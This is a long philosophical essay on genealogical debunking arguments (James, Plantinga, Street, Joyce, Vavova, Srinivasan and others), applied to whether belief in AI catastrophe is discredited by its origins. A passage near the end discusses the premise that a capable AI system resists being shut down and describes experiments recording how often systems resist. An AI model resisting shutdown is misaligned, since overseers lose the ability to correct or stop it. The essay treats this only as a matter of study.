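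He first separates the question of how a thing came about from the question of what it is worth now. Facts about its origin can't settle its worth without a theory of which origins confer value. For example, research into who wrote the Bible will count heavily against it for someone who thinks a revelation must be free of historical mistakes and personal passions, but not for someone who thinks a revelation can be a true record of great people wrestling with their fate.

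He then points out that the medical argument would also discredit scientific theories and atheism, since they too depend on the body if every state of mind does, as medical materialists believe. If we knew the facts well enough, James says, we might find "the liver" behind the opinions of the sturdy atheist as well as those of the anxious Methodist. A critic who cites bodily causes only against beliefs he dislikes has some other reason for disliking them. In science, nobody tries to refute an opinion by showing that its author was neurotic.

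James proposes to judge religious opinions "by their fruits", which for him include how well they fit with our other beliefs and whether they help people to live well. He says arguments from origin had seemed so effective because religious authorities had often defended their doctrines by citing an origin, such as a vision, a pope or direct inspiration. Showing that a doctrine came from somewhere else is a fair reply to that defence.

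His reply defeats arguments that only name a belief's cause, but not every debunking argument, because he allows an exception for anyone who has already worked out which kinds of cause go with which kinds of value. A critic who shows that people in a certain condition are usually wrong about a certain subject meets that exception. For example, a drug that produces false memories of eating fruit is a bodily cause, and learning about it does discredit the memory.

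Fruits are also an awkward test for a forecast. Belief in AI risk might make people kinder or more miserable, but neither effect would change how likely a catastrophe is. The fruit that matters for a forecast is how well it agrees with what people can observe.

### Plantinga's reply to Freud

The Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga distinguishes de facto objections to religious belief, which claim that it is false, from de jure objections, which claim that it is defective in some other way, whether or not it is true. Freud's objection is de jure. Plantinga interprets it as the claim that religious belief lacks warrant, the property that separates knowledge from merely true belief, because it comes from wish-fulfilment, which does not aim at truth.

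Plantinga replies with a model that he attributes to Thomas Aquinas and John Calvin. In this model, a human faculty called the *sensus divinitatis*, or sense of the divine, produces beliefs about God in many circumstances. Plantinga argues that if God exists, something like this model is probably true, and belief in God probably has warrant. So a critic who says that the belief has no warrant assumes that God does not exist. In *Rationality and public evidence*, a reply to the philosopher Richard Swinburne, Plantinga (2001) concludes that no plausible de jure objection to Christian belief is independent of whether Christianity is true.

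Srinivasan discusses a similar problem for arguments that explain away moral beliefs. Suppose a sceptic says you believe there is a computer in front of you only because your brain is in a certain state. You would answer that the explanation is incomplete, since the computer put your brain in that state. Someone who thinks moral facts affect what people believe can give the same answer to a moral sceptic, who begs the question by insisting that moral facts play no part. Srinivasan's (2015) class handout in *Genealogy of Belief* mentions Calvin's sense of the divine as a possible example of a special method that would keep a person's beliefs from going wrong.

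Gregory Dawes and Jonathan Jong think Plantinga's conclusion is too strong. In an abstract reproduced in *Dawes and Jong on Defeating Christians* (exapologist, 2014), they argue that a critic could offer a more plausible account of what causes Christian belief and use it to show that the cause is unreliable, without first having to prove that there is no God.

A little probability theory supports them. Let T be the claim that God exists and W the claim that belief in God has warrant. W is at least as probable as T and W together, so

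P(W) ≥ P(W given T) × P(T), and therefore P(T) ≤ P(W) / P(W given T).

Suppose Plantinga is right that belief in God is very likely to be warranted if God exists, and put that probability at 90 per cent. If research into the causes of religious belief lowered the probability that the belief is warranted to 18 per cent, the probability that God exists could be at most 20 per cent. Given this link between truth and warrant, evidence about the belief's causes that makes warrant less likely is also evidence against God's existence.

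A believer can still dispute whether the research should lower W so much. If God gave people a longing for him so that they would look for him, we should expect to find a wish behind religious belief, and that wish may lead to the truth. Plantinga's argument therefore works well against a critic who merely points to a wish, but much less well against one who has independent evidence that the process goes wrong.

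Believers in AI risk can't easily borrow Plantinga's defence. Nobody supposes that people would have a faculty for foreseeing an AI catastrophe just because one was coming, so the belief could be true and still come from an unreliable process. A critic can therefore question the process without assuming that AI is safe, but showing that it is unreliable does less to show that the belief is false. If there is only a 20 per cent chance that the belief is warranted given that the danger is real, the critic could lower the overall probability of warrant to 18 per cent and the danger could still be 90 per cent likely.

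### The cognitive science of religion

From the early 1990s, cognitive scientists tried to replace speculation about fathers and wishes with mechanisms they could study. *The cognitive science of religion and Christian faith* summarises the usual account, in which belief in gods is a by-product of mental abilities that evolved for other purposes, especially the ability to understand other people's minds. The best-known candidate is the "hyperactive agency detecting device". Mistaking the wind for a predator wastes a little of an animal's energy, but missing a real predator may be fatal, so evolution would favour minds that detect agents too readily. Such minds might also find agents behind storms and illnesses.

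Cognition and Culture's *Is the spell broken?* sets out the debunking argument that people have built on this idea. According to the argument, religious beliefs result from the agency detector, whose usefulness for survival is unrelated to its accuracy, since a useful detector gives many false alarms. The conclusion is that religious beliefs are unjustified.

Cognition and Culture assumes the first step "to simplify matters". The psychologist Deborah Kelemen has proposed a different source of religious belief, a readiness to see purpose and design in things, and other researchers study the fear of death and religion's role in social life. Even good evidence that people over-detect agents would not show that this is why they believe in God, since being frightened in the dark is very different from believing that one being created the universe.

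The second step is mistaken as it stands. Suppose that when the grass rustles, there is a leopard in it one time in a hundred. A nervous listener is frightened 95 per cent of the time when the leopard is there and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. About 95 per cent of her alarms are false, but after an alarm the chance of a leopard is nearly 5 per cent, more than four times what it was before. A detector can therefore supply evidence even when most of its alarms are false, and it would be useless for survival if it didn't. The debunker would do better to argue that people can check for a leopard by looking, but have no comparable way to correct a false alarm about a god.

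*El primate creyente*, the Spanish edition of a collection on the evolution of religion, lists four debunking arguments. Besides pointing to false alarms, debunkers argue that the mechanisms produce incompatible beliefs, that the beliefs are not properly related to their objects, and that natural selection has not sifted them. John Wilkins and Paul Griffiths have made a version of the last argument. A creature with false beliefs about predators tends to get eaten, so selection gives us some reason to trust beliefs about predators, but it does not correct false beliefs about gods in the same way.

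The argument from conflicting beliefs is probably the strongest. Matthew Braddock defends a version based on the many false gods people have believed in. If the same mental abilities led people to believe in Zeus, ancestral spirits and the God of Abraham, those abilities have misled most of the people who relied on them. A Christian can accept this without assuming that God does not exist, so the argument avoids Plantinga's reply. But the cognitive science adds little to it, because people knew that religions contradict one another long before anyone studied agency detection.

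Writers also disagree about what a successful argument would establish. *Does Cognitive Science of Religion Undermine Religious Belief?* distinguishes critics who say the science shows religious belief to be false from those who say it leaves that belief unjustified. The philosopher van Eyghen says science can explain religion away either by contradicting it or by making supernatural beings superfluous, and he thinks the second way is more promising. That way resembles Nietzsche's historical refutation and has the same weakness, since God is superfluous only if there is no other reason to think he exists.

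Theists such as Michael Murray reject the debunking argument. The title of his chapter with Andrew Goldberg in the same collection distinguishes explaining religion from explaining it away. One reply based on this distinction is that scientists have described the mechanism in people's heads, but God may still be the reason people have such heads. Another is that the mechanism explains a general tendency to believe in unseen agents, while a particular belief, such as belief in the resurrection, has its own history and evidence. Lim, in *Cognitive Science of Religion and Folk Theistic Belief*, argues that both kinds of reply have drawbacks, so the dispute continues.

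### What a critic of AI-risk belief can borrow

These writers traced religious belief to specific causes, such as a wish, a fear or an oversensitive detector, and argued about how those causes affect people's judgement. None of them found that a belief is unreliable simply because it is religious. James even doubted that there is any special religious emotion, and thought religious fear was ordinary fear directed at a religious object. So a critic who calls belief in AI risk religious has not yet named its cause. He has to say which mechanism he means and show that it affects the people who hold the belief.

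A tendency to detect agents too readily is a plausible candidate for explaining belief in AI catastrophe, because people do attribute minds to machines. Blaze Media (2026) reports that Richard Dawkins, the biologist who wrote *The God Delusion*, said publicly that he forgets his chatbot is a machine, and asked what consciousness is for if the chatbot isn't conscious. If a longtime opponent of religion can respond to software in this way, so can an AI researcher. But this tendency would explain only why someone sees a mind in a machine, not why they fear it, and Dawkins was delighted. To forecast extinction, someone also needs beliefs about what AI systems will be able to do and whether people can control them, which the tendency doesn't explain.

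Freud's model fits even less well. His believers get a protector, justice and another life, and he is suspicious of their doctrines because they match what people want so closely. People who expect AI to kill everyone they love get none of this. The critic in Blaze Media even complains that those he calls doomers believe "no one is coming to save the human race". Freud's gods are frightening too, but people put up with the fear in return for protection. Sankar's "god-shaped hole" might explain why someone hopes a superhuman machine will cure every disease, but not why he would expect it to exterminate him.

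A defender of the wish model could look for a less obvious wish. A person may dread a disaster and still enjoy being one of the few who saw it coming, or feel that the danger makes an ordinary career enormously important. Blaze Media hints at such a motive when it objects that the people who warn about AI expect to be given charge of it. Freud's definition allows for this, since it requires only that a wish play a large part in the belief. But the defender would then need evidence that the satisfaction led to the belief and didn't merely follow from it. Dread doesn't show that a belief is sound, either. Kahane counts pessimism among the influences that distort judgement, and an anxious person can overestimate a danger without wishing for it.

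If a religious origin made a belief unreliable, religious critics would have to doubt their own faith too. The Blaze Media critic, who writes as a Christian, objects instead that people who fear AI have left God out. He calls their fear "The Evil God Delusion" and says that no evil god exists or can exist. He grants that the fear contains some truth but says its holders stole it from Christian wisdom.

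He could say that the longing for God leads people to the truth when they direct it at God and astray when they direct it at a machine. That position is consistent, and it resembles Plantinga's picture of a faculty with a proper purpose. But a reader who doesn't share the theology has no reason to accept that the longing has been misdirected. Even a reader who does share it learns little about AI from the claim that there can be no evil god, because a machine could kill a great many people without being a god.

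## What does the evolutionary argument against morality teach about debunking?

The argument that an agent detector produced belief in gods has a counterpart in ethics. If natural selection gave people their basic moral feelings because those feelings helped them leave descendants, it is unclear why anyone should expect the feelings to be correct. Philosophers have examined this argument in detail since the mid-2000s, and their replies show which kinds of belief debunking can undermine.

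### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street aims the argument at realists about value, by which she means people who think that some truths about what is good, or about what people have reason to do, don't depend on anyone's attitudes. On this view, Hitler would have been morally depraved even if everyone had approved of him after careful thought.

Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) begins with the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures that valued their own survival and their offspring would have left more descendants than creatures drawn to mortal danger. Across cultures, people do tend to think they should protect their children, return favours and punish deliberate harm, and hardly anyone believes the reverse. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared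 food with them.

Street supposes that people inherit unreflective inclinations, which culture and reasoning then work on, rather than finished moral judgements. Her premise requires only that very different inclinations would have led to very different judgements. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers soon mate with them. If people had evolved to behave this way, they would presumably think differently about infanticide. Street admits that the biology is speculative and makes her conclusions conditional on its being roughly right.

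The realist now has to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to independent truths about value. Street argues that neither possible answer works.

Suppose there is no relation. Trusting our values is then like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. A realist may object that we can correct our values by reasoning about them. Street replies that reasoning about values always means judging some of them by others. If selection distorted most of them, we are only correcting one unreliable judgement with another.

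If there is a relation, the realist must say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value, which Street calls the tracking account. Derek Parfit suggested to her that the ability to respond to reasons might have helped humans survive as speed helped cheetahs. Street replies that this is a biological hypothesis, and she thinks a simpler one is better. On her adaptive link account, a value judgement connects a situation with a useful response, like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Ancestors who thought they should care for their children left more surviving children because they acted on that thought, whether or not it was true. This account needs no independent moral facts. It also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. The realist can hardly say that people acquired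 that tendency by recognising that it was correct.

Street concludes that realism is false, but not that nothing matters. If what is valuable ultimately depends on what we value, it is no surprise that selection left us with many correct values. On this view, breaking a bone is bad because we judge it bad and still do after testing that judgement against our other values.

### Joyce's pill

McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Joyce. One pill makes people believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo, and another makes them believe that he lost. You believe that he lost, then discover that someone once slipped you the second pill. Joyce says this should of course undermine your faith in the belief. In FitzPatrick's (2017) retelling, in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, a lottery decides which pill you get.

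The discovery shows that you would have believed Napoleon lost at Waterloo even if he had won. It doesn't show that your belief is false, since he did lose. Joyce thinks that natural selection gave us our moral beliefs in a similar way. According to Kahane, Joyce's reason is that scientists can explain the human moral sense without assuming that anything was really right or wrong in the ancestral environment. Joyce infers that we have no grounds "one way or the other" for maintaining our moral beliefs. He suggests that people could keep using moral language as a useful fiction, without believing it.

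Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, describes both Street and Joyce as arguing that our moral beliefs are systematically unjustified if realism is true. Street goes further at one point, saying that most of our value judgements are "likely to be false" on the realist's assumptions. That claim depends on how many judgements are possible. Similarly, a drifting boat is probably not in Bermuda because the ocean is large, but the fact that it drifted is not evidence that it missed Bermuda.

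McBrayer argues that learning what caused a belief undercuts it only if the cause was also the believer's evidence. Suppose you believe that incest is wrong because it seems wrong when you reflect on it. If you learn that such impressions are right only half the time, you lose your reason for the belief. If you learn instead that the belief originally came from your mother, you still have your reason, although her record on moral questions may count for or against the belief. A debunker of morality therefore has to show that our evidence for our moral beliefs consists of impressions that evolution gave us, not just that evolution influenced those beliefs.

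### Training a moral sense

FitzPatrick denies that our evidence must be so limited. People have discovered truths in algebraic topology and quantum physics by training mental capacities that evolved for other purposes. He thinks they may also have trained their capacity for moral judgement, through traditions of moral inquiry.

To explain why someone believes there are infinitely many prime numbers, you have to mention Euclid's proof and the person's grasp of it. FitzPatrick, a realist, thinks a moral belief can be explained in the same way. When people heard that the Taliban had tried to kill Malala Yousafzai for advocating girls' education, they may have judged it wrong because they recognised that it was cruel and unjust. If so, evolution does not fully explain their judgement, and the comparison with the pill fails. FitzPatrick claims only that science leaves this possibility open. He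 grants that we can't expect a belief to be reliable if trained moral judgement played no part in forming it.

Street's answer about the compass applies here too. An instrument reading may contradict a physicist's wrong theory, whatever she would like to believe, but a moral thinker can check her judgements only against other moral judgements. FitzPatrick points out that our ancestors also needed accurate judgements about what they ought to do, such as that they ought not to eat the little brown mushrooms. But he adds "given the aim of not dying", and once that aim is fixed, the judgement is about what the mushrooms do to people. Being good at such judgements doesn't show that anyone is good at judging aims.

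Mathematics is a better comparison for morality, since mathematicians don't usually test their beliefs by experiment either. *Debunking Arguments*, a chapter on mathematics and logic, argues that if evolutionary debunking arguments undermine our moral beliefs, they also undermine our mathematical ones. A reader who is confident about mathematics can take that as a reason to suspect a mistake in the argument against morality.

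McKay (2023) rejects this kind of reply in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, arguing that moral reflection is not autonomous. Its independence is probably a matter of degree. Many people have come to reject the tendency to favour their own group, which selection probably encouraged, so reflection can change what they believe. But this doesn't show whether reflection brings them closer to independent truths or only makes their values more consistent.

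### A third fact

Some realists accept that moral facts did not cause our moral beliefs. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) holds that the strongest form of the challenge is to explain why our beliefs about value should match independent truths about it. He looks for something that could connect the beliefs and the truths without either affecting the other, just as two clocks can agree because the same person set both.

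He proposes that survival or reproductive success is "at least somewhat good" (quoted in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*). Selection explains why people tend to approve of what helps them survive. If survival is good, many of those attitudes will also be correct, and their match with the moral facts is not a coincidence, even though nobody ever detected those facts. Erik Wielenberg applies a version of this reply to rights, arguing that certain mental capacities give a creature rights and also lead it to believe that it has them.

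But "survival is good" tops Street's list of judgements that selection would have given us whether or not they were true. A man who has taken the Napoleon pill could reason in the same way. The pill makes people believe that Napoleon lost, Napoleon did lose, and so the pill gives people a true belief. Every step is correct, but the man isn't entitled to assume that Napoleon lost, because he got that belief from the pill.

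Some arithmetic shows what the reply can achieve. Let M be the claim that survival is good, and R the claim that our moral beliefs are mostly reliable. Then

P(R) = P(R given M) × P(M) + P(R given not-M) × P(not-M).

Suppose R is 80 per cent likely if M is true and 10 per cent likely if M is false. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of M should give R a probability of about 77 per cent. If a debunker persuades her that she should be only 50 per cent sure of M, the probability of R falls to 45 per cent. Enoch's explanation supports the 80 per cent figure, but the debunker disputes how confident she may be about M.

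Realists can answer that a debunker can't forbid every moral assumption, since nobody could show even that eyesight is reliable without relying on the senses at some point. Sinclair (2018), in *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, thinks it is reasonable to make some assumptions about moral truth. The debunker still has to show that they are unreasonable, and to do so without making the debunking argument unnecessary. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that if pleasure is usually good, selection has led people towards true beliefs about value, even though it was not tracking those truths. If pleasure is not usually good, those beliefs are mistaken and the sceptical conclusion is correct. He concludes that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge.

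I think these replies show that moral beliefs could be reliable even if people have no special faculty for detecting moral facts. They are much less help to someone who has already begun to doubt that survival is good. Philosophers also disagree about what connection with the truth a belief needs, and their main proposals (sensitivity, safety and explanationism) sometimes give different results.

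### How far the damage spreads

Street and Joyce offer global debunking arguments, which apply to all our moral beliefs or all our beliefs about value. Other philosophers use targeted arguments against particular intuitions. Kahane argues that targeted arguments are very hard to limit to their targets.

His main examples come from Joshua Greene and Peter Singer. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save five. Greene suggests that natural selection gave us a strong aversion to violence at close quarters, which is ancient, but not to indirect ways of killing, which are recent. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally how long a method of killing has existed. Both think such explanations help utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much well-being as possible, counting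 everyone equally.

But utilitarians rely on evolved attitudes too. Singer holds that reason extends concern for relatives and friends into concern for everyone. Kahane replies with the example of a man who spends his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his grass is nothing special, so if he counts any blades he should count all the blades in the world. But if it is pointless to count the grass in one yard, it is pointless to count all of it. Similarly, if an evolutionary explanation discredits our concern for those close to us, extending that concern to strangers doesn't make it any more justified. Utilitarians also need the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad, which are among the easiest to explain by natural selection.

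Greene finds it uncomfortable to ignore distant children in need merely because evolution left us unmoved by them. Kahane points out that evolution also explains why we care about nearby children, so a person could be consistent by caring about neither group. Egoists can't use this argument to dismiss concern for others but keep concern for themselves, because evolution explains that too.

Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have replied that belief in impartial benevolence has no such evolutionary explanation. FitzPatrick offers a possible one. Our ancestors lived mostly in small groups, where indiscriminate sympathy may have benefited those who felt it, and impartial concern for strangers may be a misfiring of that sympathy. He doesn't claim this is true. But if a merely possible explanation were enough to discredit common-sense morality, it would be enough to discredit utilitarianism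 too.

Kahane also doubts the global argument. Moral beliefs vary so much that evolution is unlikely to explain them all in a straightforward way, and he thinks a belief it explains only in part might lose only part of its justification. Still, he expects that debunking, if it works at all, will overturn a great many moral beliefs, including some of the most basic. He adds that it works only against people who think there are truths about value independent of human concerns. Someone who thinks values come from those concerns doesn't suppose that the concerns have to match anything else.

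Anyone who uses debunking selectively has to justify the selection. A critic who dismisses concern for humanity's distant future as a leftover of Christianity has to explain why the same argument doesn't discredit his concern for his contemporaries, which has much the same religious and evolutionary history. This doesn't show that the intuitions debunkers attack are correct, since the right response may be to doubt more of our values.

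### Value premises and empirical premises

The case for making AI risk a priority combines value premises with empirical ones. The value premises are about how much things matter, such as how bad extinction would be or how much future people count. The empirical premises are about what AI systems will be able to do and what they will tend to do.

One value premise is that it would be far worse for AI to kill everyone than to kill 99 per cent of people. The difference in deaths is fairly small, so the premise depends mainly on the loss of all the generations that survivors could have produced. People usually accept it because it seems right when they compare the two outcomes. They can defend it with a principle, for example that the world is better if it contains more good lives, but then they need a reason to accept the principle, and sooner or later they rely on an intuition.

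A debunker might attribute that intuition to an evolved concern for descendants, or to the Christian idea that history is leading to a fulfilment. If either fully explained it, no experiment could restore the lost support. Kahane adds that people look for more justification for a claim because they already have some reason to think it true, so someone whose only supporting intuition has been debunked may have no reason to look. But the debunker gains less than he might hope, because selection would also explain why people care so little about strangers in the remote future. The intuition that those people hardly matter is therefore just as suspect.

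An empirical premise can have a suspect origin too. One example is the premise that a capable AI system with a task to finish will tend to resist attempts to switch it off. Natural selection made people fear death, and a researcher might come to believe the premise by assuming that a machine would feel the same. If she finds out that this is where her belief came from, she can't count her hunch as evidence.

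But she can still consider the argument that a system can't finish its task once someone has switched it off. That argument doesn't require the machine to fear anything. She can also give systems tasks, tell them that a shutdown is coming, and record what they do under different instructions. How often they resist is evidence for or against the premise, whatever first made her suspect it. She has no comparable way to find out whether the loss of future generations is bad.

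Street exempts beliefs about fires, predators and cliffs from her argument, because selection favoured ancestors who got them right. That exemption does not cover beliefs about AI, which no ancestor needed to understand. Street notes that most organisms also gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies. People know about those waves because they built instruments. Tests and arguments that don't depend on the original hunch protect an empirical premise about AI in the same way.

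The protection is therefore weaker for claims that are harder to test. An experiment on an existing system shows how that system behaves, but a forecast about much more capable systems also requires a judgement about how far the result will carry over. If that judgement is only a hunch, a debunker can attack it much as they would a moral intuition, at least until someone finds a way to check it.

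The value premise also has no bearing on how likely the catastrophe is. A successful attack on concern for future generations would weaken one argument for giving AI risk priority over other dangers, but extinction would still be a serious matter because everyone alive would die. To dismiss those deaths as unimportant, a critic would have to debunk the belief that it is bad for people to be killed, which would leave him little basis for objecting to any harm the warnings do.

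## Which origins defeat a belief, and how do the tests apply to a forecast?

Guy Kahane's intuitive idea of an off-track process is clear enough to apply to a belief based on a coin flip, but it is harder to apply to belief in AI risk, because the two sides disagree about whether the process behind that belief tracks the truth. Philosophers have proposed several tests that would make the idea more exact.

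Korman and Locke (2021), in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, describe a case that any test ought to get right. Nysha reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia, and believes it. She then learns that the author has never been to Namibia, read about it, or spoken to anyone who has been there, and was making things up to publish a book. Nysha should give up her belief, even though there may well be monarchs in Namibia.

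Barker's *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* sorts recent accounts of such cases into two families, modalist and explanationist. Modalists say Nysha has learned something about other possible situations, for example that she would have believed in the butterflies even if Namibia had none. Explanationists say she has learned that her belief lacks a suitable explanatory connection with the facts about Namibia's butterflies. Korman's survey *Debunking Arguments* calls the modalist approach indirect, because it treats the missing connection only as a sign of some deeper defect. Explanationists think the missing connection is enough by itself to defeat the belief.

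### Sensitivity

A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. In McBrayer's example, you believe that your new car has a full tank because the gauge reads "full". A friend then finds that someone has cut the wire between the tank and the gauge, so the needle moves freely. If the tank were empty, the needle could still point to "full", and you would still believe the tank was full. Your belief is therefore insensitive, and you should suspend judgement. If the wire were intact, an empty tank would have moved the needle and changed your mind.

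Many people have something like this in mind when they say that believers in AI catastrophe would believe in it whatever the evidence. But an insensitive belief can still be justified. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* (Egeland, 2022) repeats an example from the philosopher Roger White. A jury has fingerprints, eyewitness reports and matching DNA from the murder weapon. To convict, the jurors must reject the theory that somebody framed the defendant by planting all the evidence. If that theory were true, they would have exactly the same evidence and would still reject it, so their rejection of it is insensitive. If insensitive beliefs were always unjustified, jurors could never justifiably convict anyone.

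The jurors have good reason to think an elaborate frame-up is improbable, while the driver with the broken gauge has only the gauge to go on. So a critic who describes a possible situation in which AI is safe and people fear it anyway also has to show that the believers have no good reason to think they are not in that situation.

### Safety

A belief is safe if the person could not easily have been wrong about the matter. "Easily" limits the test to possibilities close to the actual situation. If nobody had the means or motive to frame the defendant, a frame-up is a remote possibility, so the jurors could not easily have been wrong. Nysha's belief is unsafe, because an author who was inventing Namibia's wildlife might just as well have given the country a different butterfly.

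Dan Baras and Justin Clarke-Doane defend the modalist approach in *Modal Security* (2021). In their view, information undercuts a belief only by giving the believer reason to doubt that the belief is both sensitive and safe. Showing that the facts played no part in producing a belief would therefore not be enough to undercut it, because the belief might still be one that could not easily have been wrong.

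Korman and Locke reply with a case about Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Fred believes the theorem because he remembers hearing from a mathematician friend that someone had proved it. He then learns that he actually heard this from a member of the Fermat Society. Its members are Fermat's descendants, who have no interest in mathematics and no idea whether a proof exists. They tell everyone that the theorem has been proved because they hope to profit from its fame. They targeted Fred because he likes to impress people with mathematical trivia, and they always convince the people they target.

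Fred has clearly lost his reason for believing the theorem. But a mathematical truth could not have been false, and the society would have got Fred to believe it one way or another. While he still believes the theorem, he should think that he could not easily have been wrong about it. The safety test therefore gives him no reason to stop believing it.

Baras and Clarke-Doane give a stricter version of the test, in which a belief is safe only if the person could not easily have formed similar false beliefs by the same method. This version may handle Fred's case, depending on what his method was. He might have been trusting what people tell him, trusting the Fermat Society, or trusting people with ulterior motives, and these methods differ greatly in how often they lead to error. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Baras and Clarke-Doane acknowledge it and point out that most other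 theories of knowledge have it too.

Egeland doubts that justified beliefs have to be safe. In one example, a young girl asks her mother where babies come from. The mother plans to say that storks bring them but, to her own surprise, tells the truth. The girl could easily have ended up with a false belief, so her belief isn't safe, yet she seems justified in holding it.

This case shows that an unsafe belief can be justified, but debunkers are asking about a person who finds out that her belief is unsafe. If an aunt tells the girl only that her mother had a fairy tale ready, the girl has some reason to wonder which story she heard. Korman and Locke allow for this by stating every test in terms of what a person is entitled to believe. Under their version of the safety test, a belief is defeated when the person is no longer entitled to think that it is safe.

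Being right by luck doesn't always undermine a belief either. Korman's survey gives the example of a teacher who looks at next term's class list and finds that all 30 students are called Sam. This is a massive coincidence, but the list is good evidence for it. Freud thought it would be odd if religious doctrines that match our wishes so closely were also true, and a critic might say the same of a forecast of AI catastrophe that began as a religious longing. A believer whose evidence didn't come from the longing can, like the teacher with the list, accept that the coincidence is odd and still keep the belief.

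### Good independent reason to think yourself mistaken

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford and accepted the distinction between analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", which are true because of what the words mean, and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. He noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected the distinction. He had chosen Oxford over Harvard for reasons unrelated to the merits of the distinction, and suspected that he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard.

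It is unsettling to discover that a belief was shaped by one's upbringing, but it is hard to say why. Egeland observes that someone raised by a tribe of flat-earthers would believe that the earth is flat, and that this gives nobody a reason to doubt that it is round. So a person can know that a different upbringing would have led her to the opposite belief without having any reason to give up the one she holds.

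Katia Vavova proposes a test for such cases in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018). You should lower your confidence in a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or on the reasoning that led you to it. An example that McBrayer uses for another purpose illustrates this. You draw a marble from an urn without looking at it, then learn that 90 per cent of the marbles in the urn are white. You now have good reason to think yours is white, even though you haven't examined it. In the same way, you can learn that a source is usually wrong without examining the particular thing it told you.

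McBrayer also describes a forecast that would fail this test. In his example, you believe the world will end on 31 December, then discover that you got the belief from a charlatan who has predicted the end of the world every year for many years. His record shows that his word is worthless, even if you know no astronomy. It gives you a reason to doubt the belief without assuming anything about this year's prediction.

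Vavova's test requires a positive reason to think you are mistaken, so a debunker must do more than point out that you can't prove your own reliability. But it is hard to decide how much you have to set aside before judging whether you are likely to be mistaken. If Cohen sets aside nothing, he can argue that the distinction is sound, that Harvard taught people to reject it, and that he was therefore lucky to go to Oxford. No belief could be debunked if people could reason like that. If he sets aside everything he believes about language and meaning, he has no way to judge whether Oxford or Harvard is the better guide.

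Korman and Locke allow a kind of reply that Vavova's requirement of independence is meant to rule out. They imagine a woman who believes in a Creator of All Things and learns that her belief is a by-product of evolution. She reasons that the Creator made everything, including evolution, so the Creator does explain her belief. Many people would accuse her of begging the question. Korman and Locke think she may reason this way while she is finding out whether her belief survives the test, because forbidding her to use the belief assumes that it has already failed.

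In *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), White drew a different lesson from Cohen's case. He distinguished two ways a belief's origin can count against it. A blocking debunker prevents the belief from being justified in the first place, whether or not the person knows about it, as when someone believes something only out of wishful thinking. With an undermining debunker, the belief may have been justified until the person learned where it came from, as in Barker's story about the drug that produces false memories of eating fruit. White thought that Cohen's discovery doesn't fit either description very well, and that much of what is troubling about it is disagreement, since able philosophers who know the same arguments as Cohen have come to the opposite conclusion.

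Small changes to the story support White. Suppose Harvard had never offered Cohen a place, so he could not easily have gone there. The Harvard philosophers would still disagree with him, and he would have about as much reason to worry as before. Or suppose going to Harvard would have changed his mind only because somebody there was drugging the students. He would then have no reason to care what he would have believed if he had gone.

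Suppose, similarly, that Evan Hubinger would think AI harmless if he had made different friends at university. If White is right, this matters mainly because it draws attention to informed people who do think AI harmless. Their disagreement gives Hubinger a reason to lower his estimate of the risk and gives them an equal reason to raise theirs. If a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and an equally well-informed colleague puts it at 1 per cent, each should move some way towards the other. A critic who thinks only the believers should move has to show that they are worse placed to judge than the people who disagree with them.

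### Srinivasan on genealogical anxiety

In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, Srinivasan (2019) calls the worry that learning where our beliefs, values and concepts came from will somehow discredit them "genealogical anxiety". The worry goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses and cattle could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses and cattle. His remark makes Greek religion seem less credible, even though it doesn't rule out gods who look human.

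Xenophanes and modern evolutionary debunkers both charge beliefs with what Srinivasan calls alethic indifference, meaning that we have no independent reason to expect the mechanism that produced them to yield true beliefs. She doubts that this deprives anyone of knowledge. She thinks the safety test is the debunker's best hope, but that using it is likely to beg the question. Suppose a critic tells her that she is a feminist only because of leftist indoctrination, and that a different education would have given her different views. She will answer that she doesn't simply believe what her teachers told her. She reflects on women's experiences with the help of feminist theory, while people with patriarchal beliefs use a different and worse method. The critic will object that she can call her method better only by assuming that feminism is true, but he begs the question too, since he can treat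 the two methods as the same only by assuming that feminism is false.

She adds that the argument threatens one of its own premises, that knowledge requires safety. Philosophers who trained recently at Oxford are much more likely than others to believe this, so if beliefs that depend on a person's education are unjustified, this one is too.

A dispute about AI risk can be circular in the same way. A critic says that a researcher's method is to believe what her friends in effective altruism believe, while the researcher says that her method is to read arguments and run experiments. But they can find out who is right without first settling how dangerous AI is. They can ask, as with Kahane's doting mother, whether the researcher's estimate changes when the experiments go against it. Srinivasan's feminist has no equally neutral test, because her opponents would not accept her interpretation of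 the experiences she reflects on.

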